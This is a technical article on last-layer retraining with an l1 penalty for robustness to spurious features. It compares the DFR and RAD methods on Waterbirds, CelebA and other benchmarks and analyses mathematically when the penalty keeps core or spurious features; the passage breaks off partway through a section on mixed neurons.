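# Last-layer retraining with an l1 penalty: when it selects core features and when it selects spurious ones

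## Spurious features, groups and the last layer of a classifier

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label only because of how people collected the data. A core feature predicts the label in every part of the data. For a classifier of bird photographs, the shape of the bill is a core feature and the lake behind a duck is a spurious one. The lake helps the classifier recognize ducks photographed on lakes but misleads it when a duck is on a lawn. Neural networks learn both kinds of feature in ordinary training, and they often give spurious features enough weight to misclassify inputs where the two kinds predict different labels.

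Last-layer retraining can repair such a network with little compute. It refits only the final layer, a linear classifier, on a small dataset. The refitting often includes an l1 penalty, which discourages large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. Researchers have claimed that this penalty selects core features under some conditions and spurious ones under others. Both claims depend on a few definitions, which are easiest to explain with one dataset.

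### Waterbirds and its four groups

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds and every other species as landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest, and they swapped the backgrounds for the remaining 5% of each.

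A group consists of all examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, for which Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give these counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
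| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. They have few training examples, and their backgrounds usually appear with the other label.

A classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, an accuracy of 95.0%, but gets all 240 minority images wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all the groups, is zero. Most work on spurious features reports worst-group accuracy alongside average accuracy because such failures barely affect the average.

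Real networks do better than that, but by less than their average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, in the standard way, by minimising the average loss over the training set. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). On the Waterbirds test set, the network reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

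The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it learned nothing from those rare examples that carried over to new birds. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can happen in a toy problem with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. Standard training on this problem produces a classifier that separates the majority examples by the spurious feature and memorises the minority examples by their noise. New examples have different noise, so the memorisation doesn't help at test time.

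### The last layer and its objective

We can divide a network into a feature extractor and a last layer. The feature extractor is everything before the last layer, and it turns an image x into a list of numbers z (2,048 of them in ResNet-50). The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score w·z + b, where w is the list of weights. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the predicted class. With more classes, the layer has a separate list of weights for each class.

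The 2,048 coordinates of z come without labels. One may respond mostly to feathers, another mostly to waves, and many to a mixture, so calling a single coordinate "core" or "spurious" is a simplification.

Last-layer retraining freezes the feature extractor and fits a new w and b. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) run each image in the retraining data through the frozen network once and save its features. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one, then discard the old last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression. The rescaling matters because the penalty grows with the size of a weight. Without rescaling, a feature with a larger scale would need a smaller weight to have the same effect, so it would be penalized less.

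For two classes, with labels y coded as −1 and +1, n retraining examples and m features, the new layer minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}|w_j|$$

The first term is the mean logistic loss. An example adds almost nothing to it when its score is large and has the right sign, about 0.69 when the score is zero, and more and more as the score grows in the wrong direction. The second term is the l1 penalty: the sum of the absolute weights, times a strength λ that the experimenter chooses. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, write the same objective with an extra factor in front of each example's loss, so that some examples can count for more than others. (Papers often report the inverse of λ, as common software does. A small value then means a strong penalty.)

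The main alternative is the l2 penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Both penalties pull weights towards zero, but the l2 penalty pulls less as a weight gets smaller. When λ = 0.1, shrinking a weight of 0.01 lowers the l1 penalty at a rate of 0.1, the same rate as for a weight of 5, but lowers the l2 penalty at a rate of only 0.002. An l2 penalty therefore leaves most weights small but not zero. Under an l1 penalty, a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the mean loss at a rate greater than λ. A feature with zero weight has no effect on the classifier's output, so an l1 penalty "selects" the features whose weights are not zero.

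The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a group-balanced dataset drawn from that set, with the same number of examples from every group, has 532 images. That is about a quarter of the number of features. With so few examples, many different choices of w will usually classify all of them correctly, and the penalty determines which one is learned.

The objective contains features, labels and weights, and the groups affect it only through which examples are in the sum and in what proportions.

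### The other benchmarks

Four more datasets recur in this literature.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity face images. The label is whether the person has blond hair, the spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest training group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. The label and the spurious attribute are less strongly linked than in Waterbirds. By the counts of Idrissi and colleagues, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is always "not blond". Even so, Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training reached only 41.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 94.8% average accuracy.

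CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not. In one version, the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions any demographic identity, such as a religion, race or gender. The smallest group in this version is toxic comments that mention none, with 12,731 of about 269,000 comments. Kirichenko and colleagues instead treat eight identities separately and report the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, so worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

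MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Of the pairs with one of these words, 76.1% are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the other pairs. The smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs, and in it the second sentence follows from the first and contains one of these words.

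Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits in artificial colours. In the version that Stromberg and colleagues use, the label is whether the digit is below five, and about 90% of the digits in each class have that class's usual colour. The smallest group is the digits of five or above that don't have their class's usual colour, with 1,398 of 30,000 images. Kirichenko and colleagues use a harder version with five classes and five colours, in which the link between colour and class can be perfect.

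Kirichenko and colleagues list the landbird counts in Waterbirds as waterbird counts, and so do Idrissi and colleagues. The smallest group is waterbirds on land, as Sagawa and colleagues said when they made the dataset. Stromberg and colleagues have the groups in the right order, with slightly different counts (3,506, 185, 55 and 1,049). Hill and colleagues point out that some of the bird labels are also wrong, but they use the standard uncorrected labels.

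Small differences in worst-group accuracy are also somewhat unreliable, because the score can depend on very few test images. CelebA's test set has only 180 images of blond men. For a model with 88.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 2.3 points from the size of the test group alone.

### Where the retraining data come from

Most experiments take their retraining data from a benchmark's validation set, and the validation sets differ in a way that matters a good deal. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could choose the backgrounds. For validation and testing they put half of each class on land and half on water, to have enough rare examples to measure. They could not produce extra blond men for CelebA, whose validation set keeps the imbalance of the training set. The group counts show the difference:

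| Share of images | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, among images with a water background | 85.2% | 22.2% |
| Waterbirds, among images with a land background | 1.6% | 22.2% |
| Blond people, among women in CelebA | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Blond people, among men in CelebA | 2.0% | 2.2% |

In the Waterbirds validation set, the background carries no information about the bird, although the set is not quite group-balanced because it has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. In CelebA's validation set, gender is almost exactly as useful to a classifier as it was to the original network. To avoid the uninformative background, Hill and colleagues take their Waterbirds retraining data from the training set, where the background does predict the bird. Two "Waterbirds" results may therefore come from retraining data that differ in whether the background is informative.

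An early experiment suggested that the effect of a penalty depends on the rest of the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues raised the l2 penalty on their whole Waterbirds network from 0.0001 to 1.0. Under standard training, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. When they instead trained the network to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group, the same increase in the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%. This is at most suggestive for last-layer retraining with an l1 penalty, because the experiment used an l2 penalty on the whole network, and a stronger l2 penalty brought no improvement on MultiNLI.

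Kirichenko and colleagues use an l1 penalty on group-balanced data in deep feature reweighting (DFR), and Stromberg and colleagues interpret the penalty there as selecting core features. In their own method, regularized annotation of domains (RAD), Stromberg and colleagues use a much stronger l1 penalty on imbalanced data to select spurious features. These opposite results raise the question of whether the penalty itself favours core features or favours whatever best predicts the label in the data used.

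## The two methods and the reasons their authors give

DFR and RAD both fit a last layer with an l1 penalty, but RAD fits two, one to find minority examples and one to serve as the final classifier. The two papers give different reasons for the penalty, and the idea that it selects core features comes from the later paper, on RAD.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues begin with standard training on the full, imbalanced training set, without group labels. For images, they train a ResNet-50, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds or 50 on CelebA. For text, they train BERT, a language model, for five epochs. Their method relies on the network having learned core features, even if its original last layer gives them too little weight.

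They then extract and standardise the features, using means and standard deviations from the retraining data. Test examples get the same shift and scaling.

Next they balance the groups by keeping every example in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. On CelebA, they keep all 182 images of blond men in the validation set and 182 images from each other group, or 728 of 19,867 images. On CivilComments, where the groups overlap, they assign each comment to the smallest group that contains it. They discard the surplus instead of sampling the rare examples more often, a detail they call "hugely important".

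The retraining data come from the validation set because the network has already fitted the training set. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained on a balanced part of the CelebA training set instead, they got 80.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.3% from validation data. They argue that the network produces different features for minority images it has trained on than for new images from the same group, so a last layer retrained on training images would fit one distribution of features and have to classify another.

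The fit has one setting, the inverse penalty strength C. Kirichenko and colleagues try seven values of C: 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. They split the validation set in half, fit on balanced data from one half, and choose the C with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half. Then they refit with that C on balanced data from the whole validation set.

They use scikit-learn, which multiplies the summed loss by C, so λ = 1/(Cn) in the mean-loss objective. With 532 Waterbirds images, the seven values run from λ ≈ 0.002 to λ ≈ 0.19. The upper end is a strong penalty, because when all weights are zero, raising the weight of one standardised feature lowers the mean loss at a rate of at most 0.5, and only a perfect predictor of the label would reach that rate. The final refit doubles n at the same C, which halves λ, so its penalty is weaker than the one they tuned.

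In the last step, Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the final fit ten times on different random balanced subsets and average the weights. Every subset contains the whole smallest group, so only the examples sampled from the other groups vary. These vary a lot on CelebA, where each subset has 182 of the 8,276 non-blond men, and less on Waterbirds, where it has 133 of about 466 landbirds on each background. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85% worst-group accuracy and an average of three reached 88.6%. When Stromberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten fits, averaging raised their CelebA result from 84.1% to 87.3% and cut the standard deviation between runs from 3.25 points to 0.46, but it barely changed the Waterbirds result (91.6% to 91.8%).

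Averaging also makes the layer less sparse. Unless weights happen to cancel exactly, which is unlikely, an averaged weight is zero only if all ten fits set it to zero. Suppose each fit keeps 100 of the 2,048 features. The average then keeps 100 features if all ten fits keep the same ones, about 807 if each fit chooses independently at random, and 1,000 if no two fits share a feature. A feature that enters only one fit gets a tenth of the weight it had there. The DFR layer may therefore give small weights to many features that most of the fits dropped, so it isn't a clean list of what the penalty selected.

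### Regularized annotation of domains

RAD is meant for retraining sets without group labels. Stromberg and colleagues retrain on half of the validation set, ignoring its group labels, and use the other half with its group labels to choose the method's settings.

The procedure has two steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier, the identification model, to the imbalanced retraining data with an l1 penalty of strength λ_ID.
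2. Classify the same examples with it. Set a mark d̃ to 1 for each example it gets wrong and to 0 for each one it gets right.

The examples with d̃ = 1 are the presumed minority. RAD-UW then fits a new last layer to all the examples by minimising the l1-penalised mean loss, with the loss of each presumed minority example multiplied by a factor c that the experimenter chooses. The penalty strength λ in this fit is set separately from λ_ID. RAD-UW uses only this second classifier to make predictions.

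The identification model classifies the same examples it was trained on, so the method fails if the model can memorise them. Half of the Waterbirds validation set is only about 600 images, so an unpenalised classifier could get all of them right and leave no errors to mark. A strong penalty is therefore useful in the first step even if it doesn't favour spurious features.

The marking step also depends on the identification model making errors on the right examples. Suppose the penalty works as intended and the model uses only the spurious feature. On Coloured MNIST, its errors would be exactly the minority digits, 1,482 of the 15,000 in the validation set. On CelebA, the best guess from gender alone is always "not blond", so its errors would be all 3,056 blond people, of whom 94% are women. Upweighting them would make up for the shortage of blond people in general, rather than of blond men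 in particular. RAD would therefore work best on CelebA with a model that relies on the spurious feature enough to get most blond men wrong, but still uses core features well enough to get most blond women right.

Stromberg and colleagues search over these settings:

| Dataset | λ_ID | Epochs for the identification model | Factor c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,000 to 10,000,000 | 60 | 5 to 20 |
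| CelebA | 1,000 to 10,000,000 | 6 | 20 to 40 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.01 to 10 | 6 | 20 to 40 |
| CivilComments and MultiNLI | 1,000 to 10,000,000 | 6 | 4 to 10 |

They try 20 values of λ_ID, 20 of λ and five of c, or up to 2,000 combinations, compared with seven settings for DFR. They tune c because the marks only separate a presumed minority of examples from the rest, and the marked examples may not match the real groups.

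The values of c searched on Coloured MNIST suggest that RAD's marks are imperfect. If RAD marked exactly the minority digits, a factor of about 9 would give the marked and unmarked digits equal total weight. The smallest factor in the search is 20, which with perfect marks would make each colour predict the opposite label in the weighted data. Perhaps the identification model classifies many minority digits correctly and so marks only some of them.

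The values of λ_ID are harder to interpret because Stromberg and colleagues don't write out an objective for the first step. If they use the mean loss, as in the retraining step, then λ_ID = 1,000 is 2,000 times the 0.5 at which every weight on a standardised feature becomes zero. At the exact minimum, the identification model would give every example the more common label. If they instead sum the loss over the roughly 9,900 CelebA images, λ_ID = 1,000 corresponds to about 0.1 on the mean-loss scale, which is reasonable, but most values in the range would still make the penalty too strong.

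The fit probably never gets near that minimum, because Stromberg and colleagues train the identification model by small gradient steps, for only six epochs on most datasets. The result then depends on the initial weights and the stopping time as well as on the penalty. Their optimiser, AdamW, also applies weight decay, which shrinks all weights in proportion to their size, much as an l2 penalty does. Ordinary gradient steps on an l1 penalty usually leave weights close to zero but not exactly zero. So "selecting" features in RAD's first step can only mean giving some features much larger weights than others, whereas each DFR fit gives unselected features a weight of exactly zero.

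### Why the same penalty would do opposite jobs

RAD-UW uses an l1 penalty in both of its fits, first to make a classifier that relies on spurious features and then to make one that doesn't. Stromberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss weights. They write that in the first fit the penalty encourages the model "to misclassify minority points". In the second, the minority is upweighted, so the penalty favors features that do well on both the majority and the minority over spurious features that help only on the majority.

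Coloured MNIST shows how this could work. In the imbalanced data, a classifier that starts to use colour lowers its loss on about 90% of the digits and raises it on about 10%. The net reduction is large and can easily exceed the penalty added by a larger weight on colour. If each digit in the 10% counts nine times as much in the loss, the reduction and the increase cancel, so a weight on colour adds to the penalty without lowering the loss. The shape of the digit predicts the label in both parts of the data, so using it still lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty has the same form in both fits and contains no information about which features are core. Reweighting changes how much each feature lowers the loss.

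This explains why the second fit would drop colour, but not why the first would drop shape, which also predicts the label in imbalanced data. To explain the first, Stromberg and colleagues point to the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty leaves fewer features with nonzero weights, and they expect the spurious features to be among those that remain. This happens only if the spurious features lower the loss more than the core features do, which depends on how well each kind predicts the label in the data.

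They come closest to arguing for this when they discuss Coloured MNIST. They say that the link between colour and label is "quite easy to learn", so a small penalty is enough, and they use much smaller values of λ_ID there than on the other datasets. This suggests that they think spurious features are easier to learn than core ones. But gender is not obviously easier to read from ResNet-50's features than hair colour, especially after the network has been trained for 50 epochs to predict hair colour.

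### What each paper says about the penalty

Kirichenko and colleagues justify the l1 penalty by the small size of the retraining set, which on Waterbirds has about 500 examples for 2,048 features. They use the penalty "to allow the model to learn sparse solutions and drop irrelevant features". This is the usual statistical argument for an l1 penalty. With more features than examples, many features will match the labels by chance, and a classifier that uses them will do worse on new data.

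Their choices in other experiments fit this reason. To make an ImageNet classifier rely less on backgrounds, they retrained its last layer on up to 45,000 images with randomly chosen backgrounds. They used an l2 penalty because, with that many images, they didn't need l1. To make a classifier rely less on texture, they retrained on more than a million images with no penalty. In both cases they wanted to reduce reliance on a misleading feature, just as on Waterbirds. If they had thought the l1 penalty separated core features from spurious ones, they would have had a reason to use it there too.

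They instead attribute DFR's success to the retraining data. They say the spurious feature doesn't predict the label in that data, so the new layer learns to give it little weight.

"Irrelevant features" might include backgrounds as well as noise, because Kirichenko and colleagues introduce spurious correlations as patterns that are "irrelevant to the true labeling function". On group-balanced data the background is uninformative, so a penalty that removes uninformative features should tend to remove it. But Kirichenko and colleagues never say that the penalty selects core features.

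According to Stromberg and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues argue that an l1 penalty "helps to select only 'core features' when trained on a group-balanced dataset". Stromberg and colleagues add their own claim that "the same penalty with a large multiplicative factor" will, on the original imbalanced data, "help to select spuriously correlated features". They therefore change both the balance of the data and the strength of the penalty. If the identification model does behave differently from DFR, we can't tell from this comparison alone which change was responsible.

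Stromberg and colleagues call the argument an intuition and don't prove it. Their theorems are about balancing the groups when some group labels are wrong, for classifiers with no l1 penalty.

Their introduction overstates how well one claim supports the other. They say that strong l1 regularisation plus balancing helps a classifier learn core features, and "thus" that regularisation without balancing can be used to learn spurious ones. But removing the balancing makes the spurious features informative again while leaving the core features informative, so a penalised classifier might keep either kind or both. The first claim also gives little support to the second if DFR learns core features because of the balanced data, as Kirichenko and colleagues believe.

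The February 2024 version omits the word "thus", makes the loss weight c depend on the class as well as on the mark, and does not explain what the penalty does in the second fit. By June 2024 Stromberg and colleagues had added that explanation, along with a test that replaces the l1 penalty with an l2 penalty in each fit. The paper appeared in a journal in December 2024, listed under a new title, *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024). The sentence with the two claims is the same in all three versions.

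In the journal version, Stromberg and colleagues make one stronger claim. They compare RAD with a method that takes its errors from the network's original last layer, and say that the benefit of fitting a new identification model is that "we can force the model to rely more strongly on spurious correlations". As evidence, they cite large performance gains on some datasets. Those gains come from the final classifier, after upweighting and a second fit, so they are only indirect evidence about which features the identification model uses.

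## What an l1 penalty keeps: a mathematical analysis

The l1 penalty treats all features alike, so any preference for core or spurious features must come from the loss. We can find this preference by working out when a weight becomes nonzero.

### When a weight leaves zero

Let g_j be the slope of the mean loss with respect to weight w_j. A small step t away from zero lowers the loss by at most about |g_j|·t and raises the penalty by λt, so it pays off only if |g_j| is larger than λ. At the minimum of the whole objective, every weight therefore satisfies

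$$w_j=0 \;\text{ and }\; |g_j|\le\lambda, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w_j\neq 0 \;\text{ and }\; g_j=-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$$

Once a weight is nonzero, it grows until further growth would increase the penalty as much as it reduces the loss. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) starts from the same conditions for the lasso, which is linear regression with an l1 penalty.

The slope has a simple meaning if we replace the logistic loss with half the mean squared error. It is then

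$$g_j=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,(y_i-w\cdot z_i-b)$$

The term in brackets is the residual, the part of the label that the classifier has not yet explained. When all weights are zero and the two classes are equally common, the residual is the label itself, and |g_j| is the size of the correlation between standardised feature j and the label. If λ is above the largest of these correlations, every weight stays at zero. If λ is just below the largest, only the feature most correlated with the label gets a nonzero weight. As λ falls further, features enter according to how strongly they correlate with the residual, so a feature that repeats information already in the classifier may enter late or never.

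With the logistic loss, the first feature to enter is still the one most correlated with the label. At zero weights, the slope for each feature is its correlation with the label times √(p(1−p)), where p is the share of one class. This factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change their order, and it equals 1/2 when the classes are equally common.

Under this entry rule, a strong l1 penalty keeps the feature that best matches the label in the retraining data, so those data determine whether it keeps a core or a spurious feature.

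### Balanced data

A small example shows how this works. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The label y is −1 or +1 equally often. The spurious attribute a, also −1 or +1, equals y in a share q of the examples of each class. The network has one core and one spurious feature:

$$z_{\text{core}}=0.6\,y+0.8\,\varepsilon_1,\qquad z_{\text{spur}}=0.9\,a+0.436\,\varepsilon_2$$

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the coefficients give both features variance 1. The spurious feature is less noisy, so its sign matches the attribute 98% of the time, while the core feature's sign matches the label 77% of the time. The core feature's correlation with the label is 0.6, and the spurious feature's is 0.9(2q − 1). The results are for unlimited data unless a number of examples is given.

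On balanced data, q is 0.5 and the spurious feature is uncorrelated with both the label and the core feature. The slope for the spurious weight is then zero whatever the core weight is, and the spurious weight stays at zero at every λ. This includes λ = 0, so balancing alone removes the spurious feature. For λ below 0.6, the core weight is 0.6 − λ. All these values of λ give the same classifier because only the sign of the score matters, and that classifier is 77% accurate in every group.

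*NeuronTune* (2025) proves a similar result for a different linear model. After last-layer retraining without an l1 penalty, the spurious weight is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of retraining examples in which the spurious attribute agrees with the label. This weight too is zero at p = 0.5.

The penalty is useful in practice because real retraining sets are small, so a feature with no relation to the label still correlates with it by chance. With 500 examples, the standard deviation of this correlation is 1/√500, or 0.045. Among 2,048 such features, the largest correlation is typically about 0.16. A standard bound, √(2 ln(2m)/n) for m features and n examples, gives 0.18, and the largest correlation exceeds that in fewer than one dataset in ten.

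A λ of 0.16 to 0.18 would therefore usually keep out every pure-noise feature. On the logistic scale, this is 0.08 to 0.09, or a C of 0.02 to 0.025, which lies between the two smallest values in DFR's search. A somewhat weaker penalty would also work, because the residual shrinks once the core feature has a nonzero weight. In the example, λ ≈ 0.13 is enough.

The same rule removes weak core features. At DFR's strongest setting, with 532 examples, a neuron generally needs a correlation of about 0.38 with the label to get any weight. A neuron that detects a rare but reliable detail of a bill may well fall below that.

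Exact balance also protects against the spurious feature in small samples. If the attribute agrees with the label in exactly half of the examples, only the noise in the spurious feature can correlate with the label by chance. In the example, the standard deviation of the spurious feature's chance correlation is then about 0.02, less than half that of a pure-noise feature. So on balanced data the penalty mostly removes noise features. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' reason for using the penalty, which is the small number of examples. The penalty then "selects core features" in the limited sense that only core features correlate with the label by more than chance.

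### Why l1 rather than l2 for removing noise

An l2 penalty also limits the effect of noise features, but in theory it can need many more training examples to do so. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) studies logistic regression with many features, only a few of which matter. With an l1 penalty tuned on held-out data, the number of examples needed to predict almost as well as the best classifier that uses only those few features grows with the logarithm of the total number of features. With an l2 penalty, the number needed grows at least linearly with the total on some problems that have a single useful feature.

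In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one useful feature, adding up to about 1,000 useless features barely affected the error under an l1 penalty. Under an l2 penalty, the error rapidly approached 50%. The l1 penalty also did better with three useful features and with features whose usefulness fell off exponentially.

The l2 result is a worst case, so it doesn't imply that an l2 penalty will do badly on a particular network's features. Ng's theorems also concern test examples from the same distribution as the training examples. A feature is useful in Ng's sense if it helps to predict the label on that distribution, so a lake in the background is useful when the data is imbalanced.

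### Imbalanced data

When the attribute matches the label in 95% of examples (q = 0.95), the spurious feature's correlation with the label rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, above the core feature's 0.6. The two features also become correlated with each other, at 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486, because both follow the label.

By the entry rule, the spurious feature gets a nonzero weight once λ drops below 0.81, and that weight is 0.81 − λ. The size of the slope for the core feature is then 0.6 − 0.486(0.81 − λ). The core feature enters when this equals λ, at λ ≈ 0.40. The classifier therefore uses only the spurious feature when λ is between 0.40 and 0.81. With the logistic loss, both thresholds are roughly half as large.

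| Fit on imbalanced data | Core weight relative to spurious weight | Majority examples right | Minority examples right | Minority share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.40 | 98.3% | 11% | 73% |
| l1, λ between 0.40 and 0.81 | 0 | 98.1% | 2% | 73% |
| Very strong l2 | 0.74 | 96.6% | 27% | 53% |

Stromberg and colleagues want this behaviour from RAD's identification model. The strongly l1-penalised classifier misclassifies 98% of the minority examples, so its errors include nearly all the examples that RAD should mark. About a quarter of the errors are majority examples whose spurious feature happened to be misleading.

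In this example, the two penalties have opposite effects on the core feature's relative weight. Without a penalty, that weight is fairly small because the spurious feature already explains much of what the core feature could explain. A very strong l2 penalty increases it by making all weights so small that this overlap stops mattering and the weights become proportional to the correlations, 0.6 to 0.81. A strong l1 penalty removes the core feature. If real features behaved like these, RAD should find minority examples better with l1 than with l2.

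The advantage over using no penalty is smaller. The unpenalised classifier already gets 89% of the minority wrong, and minority examples make up the same share of its errors. With unlimited data, the strong penalty therefore raises the share of the minority that RAD finds from 89% to 98%. The penalty may matter much more with few examples. It also prevents memorisation, so a better result with the penalty does not necessarily come from a preference for spurious features.

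### The same penalty with the strengths swapped

If q stays at 0.95 but the strengths are exchanged, the core feature's correlation with the label is 0.9 and the spurious feature's correlation with the attribute is 0.6. The spurious feature's correlation with the label is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. As λ decreases, the core feature enters the model at λ = 0.9 and the spurious feature enters at λ ≈ 0.20. For any λ between these values, the l1 penalty keeps only the core feature, even though the data are imbalanced.

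This classifier is right 98% of the time in every group, so its errors are spread evenly over the data and only 5% of them are minority examples. The examples RAD marks would be no richer in minority examples than a random sample. The strong penalty also raises accuracy on the minority from 96.1% to 98.1%, because the fit without a penalty gives the spurious feature a small weight.

The two versions have the same data imbalance and the same penalty, but opposite outcomes. Imbalance and a strong penalty are therefore not enough to make retraining select spurious features.

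We can state the condition in general. Let c be the core feature's correlation with the label and s the spurious feature's correlation with its attribute, both positive. With two equally common classes, a strong enough penalty keeps only the spurious feature when

$$s\,(2q-1)>c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q>\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{c}{s}\right)$$

With c = 0.6 and s = 0.9, the attribute must match the label in more than 83% of examples. If c is at least as large as s, no degree of imbalance is enough. If R is the larger of the two correlations with the label and r the smaller, the penalty keeps a single feature for λ between r(1 − R²)/(1 − rR) and R. With many features, the one with the largest correlation enters first.

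### What the condition implies for the benchmarks

The condition sets a limit for real datasets that we can compute without seeing the network's features. If a feature predicts the label only through a two-valued attribute, its correlation with the label is its correlation with the attribute times the attribute's correlation with the label. The attribute's own correlation with the label is therefore a ceiling for every purely spurious feature. The group counts of the validation sets, which supply the retraining data, give these ceilings:

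| Validation set | Correlation between spurious attribute and label |
|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST (two classes) | 0.80 |
| CelebA | 0.32 |
| MultiNLI (contradiction against the other two classes) | 0.26 |
| CivilComments (any identity mentioned) | 0.13 |
| Waterbirds | 0.00 |

On Coloured MNIST, the l1 penalty could well select colour over shape. A neuron that responds only to the digit's shape would need a correlation above about 0.8 to enter the model before a neuron that detects colour cleanly.

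On CelebA, a single neuron that detects blond hair with a correlation above 0.32 would enter before any neuron that responds only to gender. The network probably has many neurons above that threshold, because it was trained to recognise blond hair. CelebA therefore looks more like the example with the strengths swapped than the one that suits RAD, though Stromberg and colleagues don't report the correlations needed to check this.

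On Waterbirds the ceiling is zero, so the penalty could keep a pure background neuron only by chance. The retraining data also contains no spurious correlation for the identification model to learn. Stromberg and colleagues mention the balanced backgrounds only to explain why errors in the group labels hardly affect their Waterbirds results.

### When the penalty removes everything

If λ is large enough to make every weight zero, only the constant b is left, and the classifier gives every example the more common label. RAD then marks the examples of one class instead of a minority group.

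How much this matters depends on the dataset. On CelebA, the model would misclassify all the blond people, as would a model that uses only gender, and upweighting them could raise worst-group accuracy. A gain on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that the identification model has learned gender. On Coloured MNIST, where the classes are nearly equal in size, the model would misclassify all 7,389 digits of five or above. Of these, 735 (10%) have the unusual colour, the same share as in the whole validation set, so the errors would not help identify digits with the unusual colour.

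This may be one reason RAD needs a much smaller λ_ID on Coloured MNIST. It can't be the whole explanation, because MultiNLI's three classes are also nearly equal, yet Stromberg and colleagues search the large values there.

The entry rule describes the exact minimum of the objective, which RAD's identification model probably doesn't reach. We can therefore use the rule to infer what the penalty favours, but not exactly what that model has learned.

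### Signal spread over several neurons

So far each feature has had its own neuron. An l1 penalty is much more sensitive to this arrangement than an l2 penalty is.

Ng explains the difference through rotations. Rotating the data replaces each feature with a mixture of the old ones, without losing information or changing any distances. If we rotate the weights in the same way, every score stays the same and so does the sum of squared weights. Logistic regression with an l2 penalty therefore makes the same predictions before and after. The sum of absolute weights does change, so an l1 penalty can lead to a different classifier. (Standardising the features after the rotation, as DFR does, can make the l2 result change too.)

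In the imbalanced example with the original strengths, a strong penalty kept only the spurious feature. Suppose the network instead spreads that feature over four uncorrelated neurons, each with variance 1, so that the feature is half their sum. Each neuron's correlation with the label is half the feature's 0.81, or 0.405. To give the spurious feature a weight of w, the last layer must put w/2 on each neuron. This doubles the l1 penalty from λw to 2λw, while the l2 penalty stays at λw².

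The core feature still has its own neuron and a correlation of 0.6, so it now enters the model first. For λ between 0.34 and 0.60, the penalty keeps only the core feature, and the classifier gets 77% of the minority right instead of 2%, with the same images and labels. In general, spreading a feature evenly over k uncorrelated neurons divides each neuron's correlation by √k and multiplies the l1 penalty on the feature's weights by √k. If the neurons were near-copies of one another, each would keep the full correlation and the penalty would barely change.

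Mixed neurons cause a different problem, and it can arise even on balanced data. Suppose the network has two neurons, A and B:

$$A=0.87\,z_{\text{core}}+0.5\,z_{\text{spur}},\qquad B=-0.5\,z_{\text{core}}+0.87\,z_{\text{spur}}$$

At q = 0.5, the correlations of A and B with the label are 0.52 and −0.30. Without a penalty, the fit gives A a positive weight and B a negative one, in the proportion that makes their spurious parts cancel. The resulting classifier uses only the core feature and classifies 77% of each group correctly. An l2 penalty shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the spurious parts still cancel.

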